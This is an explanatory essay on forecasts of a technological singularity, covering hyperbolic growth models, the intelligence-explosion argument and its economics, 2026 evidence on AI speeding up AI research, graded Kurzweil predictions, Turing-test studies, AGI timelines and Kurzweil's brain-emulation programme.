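The most famous forecast of this kind expired a few weeks ago. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, a paper in the journal *Science*, fitted a hyperbolic curve to the population of the world. Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian-born physicist at the University of Illinois. The three used 24 published estimates of population between the years 0 and 1958, and the best fit had an ε of about 1, as Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, explains. Their formula was:

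N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

In von Foerster's formula, the population N becomes infinite when t reaches 2026.87, which is Friday 13 November 2026, his 115th birthday. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* called the equations "earnest and scholarly" when the paper came out, while UIAA's *Ingenious* (2020), an article for the university's alumni, described the formula as tongue-in-cheek. Von Foerster had performed magic in his youth, so he may have chosen the date partly for show.

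Von Foerster and his colleagues had a serious argument for the curve, though. In most species, individuals compete for food, so crowding slows growth. But people can communicate and cooperate, they argued, which lets a larger population protect itself better against its environment. The growth rate then rises with the population, as a hyperbola requires.

Willms notes that in 1994, halfway to doomsday, the population was slightly ahead of the forecast. But by the start of 2020 the formula gave 26.6 billion people, when there were actually about 7.8 billion. About 8.3 billion were alive on the predicted doomsday.

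In his essay *1960*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) explains the forecast's failure through a loop. More people have more ideas, which improve technology, and better technology supports more people. The loop broke in the 1960s, when population growth began to slow although technology was still improving. Richer societies could have fed many more children, but families chose to have fewer.

This failure differs from the one Modis expected of Kurzweil's curves, where growth slows as it nears a ceiling. Population never came close to a physical limit. Its growth stopped following the hyperbola because one causal link broke. There was no warning in the nineteen centuries of data that fit the curve, because the link had held throughout. Anyone extending a hyperbola therefore needs evidence about each step of the feedback loop behind it, as well as about the curve itself. Alexander also suggested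 that AI might restore the loop by turning money into researchers, since money can grow without people having more children.

### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's 1965 passage on the ultraintelligent machine into an explicit argument, in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He used AI for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, AI+ for one more intelligent than any person, and AI++ for one as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

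1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line of Chalmers's argument includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so his argument allows for a much slower timetable than Kurzweil's.

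To support the first premise, Chalmers argued that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that the emulation would be an AI. He added that evolution produced intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to produce it too.

The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers called a method extendible if people can readily improve it to get more intelligent results. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but doing it more carefully does not produce superhuman children. He thought brain emulation had the same limitation, and The New Atlantis also reported this point from one of his talks. Emulation therefore gives the strongest reason to believe the first premise but very little reason to believe the second. Anyone who reached AI by copying brains would still need an extendible method, or would need the copies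 to find one.

The explosion depends on the third premise, in which Chalmers assumed that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every machine can design a successor 10 per cent more capable than itself, capability grows without limit. But if the gain halves each time, to 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, no machine ever gets more than about 21 per cent beyond the first, even though each one still designs a better one. An explosion therefore requires that the gains not shrink too quickly, and Chalmers had no data on whether they would.

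Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher who heard Chalmers give the argument as a talk, objected in an article carried by IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The published paper does define them, but its definitions rely on comparisons between people and mice that nobody can quantify. Prinz (2013) thought the most serious problem was that human life might end long before anyone created the singularity. That is a reason to doubt that a singularity will happen, but Chalmers had already allowed for it as a defeater. The argument's weak point remains the proportionality assumption.

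### Does each doubling of effort pay for the next?

Economists have since restated that assumption as something they can estimate. They begin with software efficiency, which measures how much computation is needed to reach a given level of AI ability. If a new training method halves the computation needed, efficiency has doubled. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that researchers calculate "effective compute" by multiplying this gain by the computation actually used. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of how long the computation needed takes to halve, all between six and eight months.

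The quantity that matters for an explosion is usually called r. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. If efficiency has tripled every year while research effort also tripled every year, r is 1. A standard model makes the link to runaway growth explicit:

dA/dt = c·R^λ·A^(1−β)

A is software efficiency and R is research effort. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel get in one another's way, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. In this model r = λ/β. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research, so R grows in proportion to A, and the equation becomes:

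dA/dt = c′·A^(1+λ−β)

This is the hyperbolic law again, with ε = λ − β, which is positive exactly when r is greater than 1. When r is below 1, progress continues, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

Small differences in r matter a great deal. Suppose λ = 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. If r = 1.2, the tenth doubling takes about two months, and efficiency rises a thousandfold in a little over three years. If r = 0.8, the tenth doubling takes more than two years, and the thousandfold gain takes about twelve years.

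Forethought, a research nonprofit, has made the fullest case that r could exceed 1. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argued that the historical evidence makes a feedback loop plausible even without more chips. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used a range for r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. They estimated a chance of about 60 per cent that fully automating AI research would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about 20 per cent that it would compress ten years into one. In their model, r falls as software nears its limits, so the explosion fades out instead of reaching infinity.

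The range is wide because the evidence is poor. Researchers can measure how fast efficiency rose, but they have to guess how much useful effort went in, since the number of researchers, their quality and their computers all grew together. Evidence from other kinds of software is also inconclusive. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimates a value a little below 1 for the chess program Stockfish, which has unusually good records. With this much uncertainty, a middle estimate of 1.2 makes it only slightly more likely than not that the loop sustains itself.

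The source of past efficiency gains also matters. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined each year's publicly known training recipe with each year's public text collection, from 2019 to 2025. At the small scale they tested, better data cut the computation needed 12-fold and better models only 3.7-fold. AI systems can filter and write training data, so this does not rule out a self-improvement loop. But part of the gain came from collecting more of the web, which can't be repeated.

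The strongest objection to Forethought is that AI research needs computing power as well as researchers. Researchers learn what works by training models, which takes chips and time. The equation above counts a thousandfold rise in AI researchers as a thousandfold rise in effort, even though the number of chips for experiments has not changed. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested this objection with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, labs could readily substitute researchers for computing power. When they allowed for the fact that frontier experiments have to grow along with the largest models, they found that the two were complements, so a shortage of one limits the other. The second model is closer to how the labs describe their work, but data on four firms over a decade are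 not enough to show which model is right. Defenders of the explosion can reply that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, which is true of small experiments but less true of tests that are informative only at full scale.

### Looking for a singularity in the economy

If the loop did run away, the effects should eventually appear in national accounts. The economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of this in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). Computing has become cheaper extremely quickly, while the economy as a whole has grown by a few per cent a year. In his analysis, whether cheaper computing speeds up total growth depends on how easily information can replace other things. If it replaces them easily, people spend an increasing share of their money on the fast-improving part of the economy, and total growth accelerates. Otherwise, the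 slow-improving parts, such as housing and care, take a rising share of spending and limit overall growth.

The same reasoning applies to production. When computers can easily replace workers, owners of capital should receive a growing share of income, capital should grow faster than output, and productivity and wages should accelerate. Nordhaus checked such predictions against mostly American data and concluded that a singularity was not near. Most of the predictions failed, including the one that productivity growth would speed up. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of the capital stock were both rising, as predicted, but so slowly that, at that pace, a singularity would be about a century or more away.

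These tests are good at detecting an explosion that is already spreading through the economy but poor at detecting one inside a few laboratories, because a lab could double its software efficiency several times before anybody's wages changed. Nordhaus's results also come from years when computers did hardly any research by themselves. They are strong evidence against Kurzweil's view that a single smooth acceleration is already under way across all technology, but only weak evidence against an explosion that starts suddenly.

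### The loop in 2026

The laboratories themselves published much better evidence in 2026. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki reported how well successive models predict a fixed sample of OpenAI's code after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The measure, log-perplexity, is a model's average surprise at each next piece of text, so lower is better. It fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, a model began producing groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. Pachocki thought a similar "avalanche" of discoveries in pretraining was conceivable as soon as 2027.

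Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines to the record, which show log-perplexity falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster.

OpenAI attributed most of the sevenfold acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing, and only a smaller part to automation, though it added that AI had made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gave a fuller version of this explanation. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, had described the model that ended this difficulty as two years of research arriving at once. Once the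 problem was solved, the company could quickly use chips that it had already accumulated. If so, the steep rise came from putting accumulated research and chips to use, and it should flatten. This explanation fits the long plateau before 2026 well, and it cannot be ruled out from METR's two lines.

Pretraining loss also misses the gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to OpenAI. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index that combines many benchmarks. A chart of loss alone therefore makes progress in 2024 and 2025 look slower than it was, and the change in 2026 look sharper.

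Broader measures show a smaller acceleration. METR also spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the same index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI but called that figure very uncertain. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, that progress may have been unusually slow in the comparison period, and that Anthropic had removed most of the key evidence from the public report.

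This is the best evidence so far that AI speeds up AI research. It doesn't show a self-sustaining loop, because a tool that doubles the pace of research once can produce the same data. Under the hyperbolic law, the pace would have to keep rising even if the laboratory stopped adding chips, and the data can't test this because Anthropic's supply of chips kept growing throughout. METR found no significant bottleneck that would halt progress over the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind several times and had little confidence in its answer.

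Anthropic staff using its best internal model estimated that they worked about twelve times as productively, while the company progressed about twice as fast. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had earlier reported that its engineers were each adding eight times as much code per day as before, but said this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used the eightfold figure to estimate that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's productivity, though colleagues disputed his assumptions. If individuals have become several times as productive while the company progresses only twice as fast, something else is limiting research, probably the computing power available for experiments.

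AI agents could ease that shortage by getting more progress out of each dollar spent on experiments. In July 2026, METR tested them on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People spent about $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the agents beat them only up to a certain budget, which ranged from $0 to $3,300 depending on the model. The contest had already been through 78 rounds of improvement, so the easy ideas were gone. The two best agents, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made the training only about 1 and 1.5 per cent faster. Gains of that size would not sustain a feedback loop, although The Decoder notes that the newest models could change this result.

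## How accurate have the forecasts been?

Kurzweil's accuracy varies a good deal by subject. Outside graders judged fewer than half of his general predictions true, and computing power has become cheaper much more slowly than he forecast. His date for human-level AI has held up far better. Most researchers once thought it decades too early, but some leading figures in the field now expect human-level AI even sooner than he predicted. Vinge's forecast of greater-than-human intelligence by 2030 could still come true.

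### Predictions for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099 in enough detail for others to check. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded his own predictions for 2009. He counted 147 and classed 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong. His supporters often cite the combined share of the first two groups, 86 per cent. In an earlier tally, reported in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he had divided the book's forecasts into 108 predictions and credited himself with 102, or 94 per cent.

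Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted people other than Kurzweil to grade Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he split them into 172 statements, which nine volunteers graded as true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. A second group, recruited through the volunteering website Youtopia, graded them separately. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019 and 34 volunteers, 24 of whom graded every statement.

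| Graders | Year forecast | Predictions | True or nearly true | False or nearly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% (and 12% partly correct) |
| Armstrong's volunteers, 2013 | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers, 2013 | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers, 2020 | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 65% |

Much of the gap comes from vague wording. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he marked this correct because people carried phones in their shirt pockets and wore music players on their sleeves. A stricter reader would say that a phone in a pocket is not embedded in the shirt. He also marked correct his prediction that three-dimensional chips would be in common use, because makers of image sensors stacked their circuits vertically, though he granted that the technique was not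 yet common in all chips.

Near misses account for more of the disagreement over Kurzweil's accuracy. He said he had made his predictions by decade, so he counted those that were only a few years from coming true as essentially correct. Some of his graders may also have been badly informed. Critics marked his prediction of telephones that translate speech as wrong, but he pointed out that translation apps were popular on several kinds of phone by December 2009.

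A forecast's score can also depend on how graders divide it up. Kurzweil wrote that drivers would use intelligent roads for long journeys, though local roads would still be conventional. Armstrong's list split this into two predictions, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true, but noted that the second was only trivially true.

Armstrong's figures are the better guide, because his volunteers' reputations did not depend on the result. The figures still depend heavily on judgement, since two groups grading the same forecasts gave scores 12 points apart. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself. He argued that getting even 30 per cent right is far better than chance, because the predictions were specific. That is fair, but beating chance is a low standard, and neither exercise graded rival forecasters of the 1990s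 on the same scale.

Kurzweil overestimated changes in hardware and biology but did much better on software, according to one reader who commented on Armstrong's results. His predictions of everyday speech recognition, machine translation and the wide use of neural networks all came true shortly before 2020, though few people in 1999 would have expected them from the trends of the time. The graders in the 2020 exercise agreed perfectly on five predictions, all of them false and all about virtual presence, such as a convincing artificial sense of touch and phone calls with three-dimensional images projected through lenses.

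### Computing power per dollar

Forecasts of computing power are easier to score because they are numerical. Kurzweil expected the fastest supercomputers to reach 10¹⁶ calculations per second around 2010, and Japan's K computer exceeded that speed in November 2011.

His forecast of what $1,000 would buy was much less accurate. The curve he fitted in 2001 gives about 1.1 × 10¹⁷ cps in 2026. For comparison, Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090 graphics card went on sale in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999. Kurzweil measured prices in constant dollars, and American consumer prices had risen about 85 per cent since 2000, so the card cost about $1,080 in 2000 dollars, which is close to his $1,000.

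The card runs faster at lower precision because less precise numbers need less circuitry, which lets a chip process more of them each second. A 32-bit number carries about seven significant figures, while a 4-bit number can take only sixteen values. Neural networks tolerate this loss of precision fairly well. Kurzweil's projections assumed the simple operations of neural networks, so the lower-precision rows are the fairer comparison.

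| Precision | cps for $1,000 in 2000 dollars | Year Kurzweil's curve reached this | Shortfall against the curve in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 9.7 × 10¹³ | 2016 | 1,100-fold |
| 16-bit | 3.9 × 10¹⁴ | 2018 | 280-fold |
| 4-bit | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ | 2020 | 70-fold |

At that price in 2026, the curve was between six and ten years too early. The curve doubles in less than a year, so even a card that gave twice as many operations per dollar would change this gap by less than a year. The data-centre chips that AI companies buy do worse on this measure. Nvidia's H100 sold for roughly $30,000 and gave about a sixth as many 16-bit operations per dollar as the graphics card.

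The gap is also widening. The previous card in the series, the RTX 4090, went on sale in October 2022 for $1,599 and gave almost exactly as many 32-bit and 16-bit operations per dollar as its successor. The curve rises nearly sixfold over the 27 months between the two releases. Recent gains have come largely from using lower-precision numbers, and there is little room left below four bits.

In 2010 Kurzweil still described the growth as "perfectly smooth" and doubly exponential. By 2024 he was telling Science Friday, an American radio programme, that the trend was "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph". The straight line fits the record better than the upward-bending curve of 2001, and it implies slower future growth. He did not change his forecast dates of 2029 and 2045.

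### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

Kurzweil also staked money on his AI forecast in 2002, when he bet Mitchell Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The Long Now Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes long-term thinking, administers the $20,000 wager, and the proceeds will go to a charity the winner chooses.

Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, set out the rules. Kurzweil and Kapor each name one member of a three-person committee, and those two choose the third. The committee picks three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges do not know. Each judge then exchanges text messages for two hours with each of four candidates, the computer and the three foils, which makes 24 hours of interviews. All the candidates may invent life stories. The computer must meet two conditions:

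- At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
- Each judge ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank equals or beats the medians of at least two foils.

The second condition is harder to meet than it looks. Suppose the judges could not tell the machine from the foils, so they ranked the four candidates at random and identified the lowest-ranked one as the machine. The machine would then meet the first condition about 84 per cent of the time but both conditions only about 56 per cent. A session has at least three such trials, and Kurzweil's rules do not specify how many the machine must pass, so the committee might have to decide.

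Kurzweil has been careful about declaring the Turing test passed. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a Ukrainian teenager, made headlines for supposedly passing it. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil found the program lacking, posted a transcript to show it, and expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass.

### Machines that pass for people

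Much stronger evidence came in 2025, when Jones and Bergen published *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. They had people hold two text conversations side by side for five minutes, one with a person and one with a machine, and then pick the human. Interrogators who were guessing would choose the machine half the time. The participants were 126 students and 158 online workers, who produced 1,023 usable games.

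Interrogators chose GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, over a real person as the human 73 per cent of the time. Meta's LLaMa-3.1 scored 56 per cent, close to an even split. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, scored 23 per cent, so the interrogators could spot a weak machine. The two higher scores depended on instructions to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. With only a brief instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa fell to 36 and 38 per cent.

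Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, added a fifteen-minute version, in which 205 online workers played 396 games. The language models were still not easy to identify. GPT-5, which replaced the withdrawn GPT-4.5, scored 59 per cent and LLaMa 56, compared with 17 for ELIZA.

Other formats give less lopsided results, though people still do badly. *Who are you?* (2026) describes an earlier game in which over 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a bot. They identified their partner correctly 68 per cent of the time overall, but only 60 per cent when the partner was a bot. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), 251 people compared real online group discussions with simulated ones and picked the real one 61 per cent of the time.

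None of this settles the bet. Kapor's representative on the committee can press for expert judges, while Jones and Bergen used ordinary people with no training or prize for being right. The bet's interviews would last two hours, eight times as long as the longest games in the study. At the pace of those games, that allows about 175 messages with each candidate, which gives judges many chances to catch a machine contradicting itself. Jones and Bergen suggest that future researchers try hour-long tests, expert judges, practice and incentives.

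Their transcripts also cast doubt on what the test measures. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Some of the most accurate verdicts came from people who picked a witness as the human because it did not know something. A machine that knows far more than any person now has to hide that to pass, and in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. Kurzweil could therefore lose his bet because a machine shows too much knowledge to pass as human.

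Kurzweil is still the favourite to win the bet. In September 2025, forecasters answering *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, put the chance that a machine passes under the bet's rules at 85 per cent. For a similar test described as long, informed and adversarial, their middle estimate was April 2029.

### Human-level AI by 2029

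Until recently, Kurzweil's date looked extreme to most researchers. In a 2016 survey led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, 352 AI researchers gave an even chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every task by 2061. In 2022 that year was 2060. In 2023 Grace's team surveyed 2,778 researchers, who gave an even chance by 2047 and a 10 per cent chance by 2027. Outperforming people at every task is harder than passing a Turing test, so these researchers disagreed with Kurzweil somewhat less than the dates suggest.

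In March 2025, AAAI, a professional association for AI, polled 475 researchers, 76 per cent of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI (Voss 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*). These researchers could still expect AGI soon, since new methods might arrive quickly.

Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reported in 2012 that experts' dates for AI looked just like those of non-experts. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), Grace traced that finding to a spreadsheet error, and both men agreed. Experts may therefore know something that outsiders do not, but the median date in surveys of experts moved by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, so it was hardly a stable estimate.

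By late 2026 several prominent forecasts gave dates close to Kurzweil's or earlier. The Free Press Journal reported in October that Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years, meaning a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. In November Shane Legg, another DeepMind founder, put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 above 50 per cent, provisionally at 65 per cent. This was consistent with his blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* from the end of 2009, which gave 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level AI and 2028 as the average of his estimates.

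Hassabis and Legg lead a company that sells AI, but people outside the laboratories have also changed their forecasts. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published in November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year he had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away or more. Ege Erdil, a researcher who debated the question on Patel's podcast later that month, remained doubtful. He gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median estimate for full automation was 2040.

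Some people think AGI already exists. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) quotes Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, as saying in September that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman as saying "I do think we're there". Neither gave a definition or a test. The society assessed the model they had in mind, GPT-6 Astra, against tests that researchers had proposed. On ARC-AGI-3, in which a program must work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard set-up and 99.9 per cent with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes four San Diego scholars who argue that current language models count as AGI by reasonable standards.

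Kurzweil has adopted a stricter definition of human-level AI. Lifeboat Foundation's *The Singularity Countdown* summarises a January 2026 interview in which he dropped the Turing test as his standard because passing it only matches an ordinary person. He now required expertise in thousands of fields and the ability to combine insights from them. In April he told the HumanX conference in San Francisco that the definition of AGI might be vague but that AGI would certainly arrive by 2029 at the latest, according to *2032년 이후 노화로 죽지 않는 시대 온다…AI로 수명 되돌려* (이, 2026), a South Korean newspaper article.

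Kurzweil's changing definition of human-level AI makes his forecast harder to score. A machine could win him the bet without meeting his newer standard, or meet that standard even though the judges easily identify it as a machine. On either definition, a date he published in 1999 is now within the range of informed forecasts, which few researchers surveyed before 2023 would have expected.

### Vinge's window

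In 1993, Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years. That period ended in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, which was impressive but well short of superhuman. Today's systems beat the best people at some kinds of intellectual work, but not yet at all of them.

Vinge's outer limit of 2030 could still hold. It is harder to meet than Kurzweil's 2029 because it requires smarter-than-human AI, not just human-level AI. Vinge would be narrowly right if Patel's forecast holds, but probably not if Erdil's does. His window was also 25 years wide, and he gave no probability for it, saying only that he would be surprised to be wrong. Even if he misses by a few years, he will have come far closer than Good, who expected an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

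### Does a good date vindicate the reasoning?

If human-level AI arrives by 2029, Kurzweil will have been right about the date but wrong about some earlier steps in his argument. Computing power became cheap years later than he forecast, and the leading AI systems did not come from copying the brain region by region. Companies made up for the price of chips by buying enormous numbers of them and training neural networks on huge collections of text.

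Forecasts are hard to score because they can come true for reasons the forecaster didn't give. One of Kurzweil's smaller predictions was that most meetings would take place remotely by 2019. This was false in 2019 and came true in 2020 because of the pandemic, so it doesn't support his account of why people would stop meeting in person.

Kurzweil held that AI would become possible once engineers had roughly as much computing power as a brain, and that growth in computing would outlast any single technology. Both claims have held up well, and they brought him closer to the present consensus than most researchers got by judging how hard the problem felt. However, they give only a rough period. He derived the exact year from assumptions about prices and brain research, and spending and methods he had not foreseen partly offset the errors in those assumptions.

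Kurzweil's 2045 date for the singularity depends much more directly on computing prices. From the curve's value in 2000 to the card of January 2025, computing power per dollar doubled about every 16 months counting 4-bit operations, and every 20 months counting 32-bit operations. At those rates, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ cps in the early 2070s or around 2090, respectively. Kurzweil expected that level by the mid-2040s. AI Impacts had already found no clear reason why a singularity should wait for that much hardware. If one does come around 2045, it will probably be because AI has sped up research, with computing prices having little effect on the timing.

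## What did Kurzweil propose to copy from the brain?

Kurzweil proposed to copy the calculations that each region of the brain performs. He did not think engineers needed the brain's complete wiring or anyone's memories. His 2029 date for human-level AI depended on getting the software of intelligence this way. In 2001 he described how to do it and offered a computer model of human hearing as evidence that the plan could work. By 2012 he was more specific, arguing that most human thought came from one kind of pattern-recognising circuit, repeated about 300 million times in the brain.

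### The procedure

The programme that Kurzweil set out in his essay, and filled in over the next few years, had five steps:

1. Scan a brain finely enough to see its neurons, their connections and the concentrations of neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals across synapses.
2. Combine the scan with laboratory studies of particular cell types to write a mathematical model of each region.
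3. Run the model as a simulation and compare its behaviour with that of the living region.
4. Work out which calculations matter, and leave out the biological detail that does not affect them.
5. Improve those algorithms, add existing AI methods, and run the result on electronic circuits, which he put at more than ten million times faster than neurons.

Scanning could start with a dead brain, frozen and examined one very thin slice at a time. Andreas Nowatzyk of Carnegie Mellon University was planning to scan a mouse's nervous system this way at a resolution finer than 200 nanometres, which Kurzweil thought was nearly fine enough. The best-known scan of a human body at the time was far too coarse. It filled 10 billion bytes, while Kurzweil estimated that a useful scan of one brain would fill thousands of trillions.

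Scanners outside the skull could sometimes pick out single cell bodies in a living brain, but not the connections between them, so Kurzweil wanted to scan from the inside. Billions of robots the size of blood cells would travel through the brain's capillaries, record every nearby neuron, and send the data out by radio. He argued that this needed no new principle, only smaller and cheaper scanners, because existing ones already gave very sharp images when they were close enough to the tissue. That understates the difficulty, because a robot that small also needs power and a way to move through the narrowest vessels without blocking them.

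### Why start from the brain?

Kurzweil's first reason for copying the brain was that it is a working example of intelligence that anyone can study. The example proves that a solution exists, but people may still be unable to understand it. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had wondered whether any brain might be slightly too simple to understand itself, since a cleverer brain would also be more complicated. Kurzweil (2006) replied that researchers were already turning data about particular regions into accurate equations soon after the data arrived. A simpler answer is that no single person has to understand the whole brain. Watts (2008), the engineer who built the hearing model, put the number of neuroscientists at about 30,000 in his slides *Commercializing Auditory Neuroscience* and argued that together they knew enough to begin.

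The second reason was that the tools of brain research improve exponentially. The neuroscientist Christof Koch accepted that the data were growing exponentially, but in a review quoted in Scientific American's *Neuroquotes of the Month...Maybe the Year*, he wrote that understanding grows less than linearly. His example was a set of basic questions about the circuits of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel raised in 1962 and that were still open fifty years later. However, one set of unanswered questions is not enough to establish a growth rate.

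His third reason was that the same wiring patterns recur throughout a region, so engineers who understood a pattern would not have to copy every connection. The cerebellum, which helps control movement, contains more than half of the brain's neurons. Kurzweil described it as four types of neuron wired together in one pattern, repeated ten billion times with slight random variation. He also argued that the brain's design must be fairly simple because the human genome is small.

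Another of Kurzweil's reasons came from his own work in pattern recognition. In an interview with Edge, he said that the brain's methods differed from those of most AI at the time but resembled the ones he used. He argued that people think too slowly to analyse each situation logically, so they rely on recognising it.

### The worked example: a model of hearing

Kurzweil's favourite evidence was a model of the auditory pathway, the chain of regions that processes sound between the ear and the cortex. Lloyd Watts built it in software, and it ran in real time.

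The chain begins in the cochlea, in the inner ear, where about 30,000 nerve fibres carry information about how much energy the sound has at each frequency from moment to moment. The signal then divides into five parallel paths. Octopus cells detect sudden sounds such as a click. The dorsal cochlear nucleus detects sharp edges in the frequency spectrum. The medial superior olive compares the times at which a sound reaches the two ears, and the lateral superior olive compares its loudness at each. A voice on the listener's right reaches the right ear up to about two-thirds of a millisecond earlier and sounds louder there, so the two comparisons together locate it. The inferior colliculus, in the midbrain, combines the results. Watts's model reproduced the signal's form at each stage as well as the final output.

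Watts (2007) writes in *Commercializing Auditory Neuroscience* that eight leading auditory neuroscientists helped with the study behind the model. He simulated one component at a time and checked each simulation with the scientists who had done the original research on that component. Most of this work took place between 1998 and 2002, when ordinary personal computers first became fast enough to run such models in real time.

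In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), Kurzweil said that the model covered about fifteen regions. He reported that when Watts gave it the psychoacoustic tests used to measure human hearing, its results were very similar to people's, but he gave no scores. The model could, for example, pick out a voice coming from one place, which helped a speech recogniser work despite background noise. In 2006 Kurzweil described a simulation of the cerebellum that had matched people in tests of skill learning, but he added that such matches do not prove the models perfect. He was right, because two quite different mechanisms can give the same answers on a short list of tests.

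Watts's company, Audience, turned the work into a chip that removes background noise from phone calls. The chip first splits sound into frequencies, much as the cochlea does, and updates the result with every audio sample, whereas the usual method often updates only every ten milliseconds. It then labels each piece of sound with features that people use to tell sources apart, such as pitch, direction and starting time. It groups pieces with similar labels, keeps the caller's group, and turns that back into audio. In one demonstration, it separated the voice of a caller on a street corner from the sounds of a passing car, a nearby conversation and a ringing phone.

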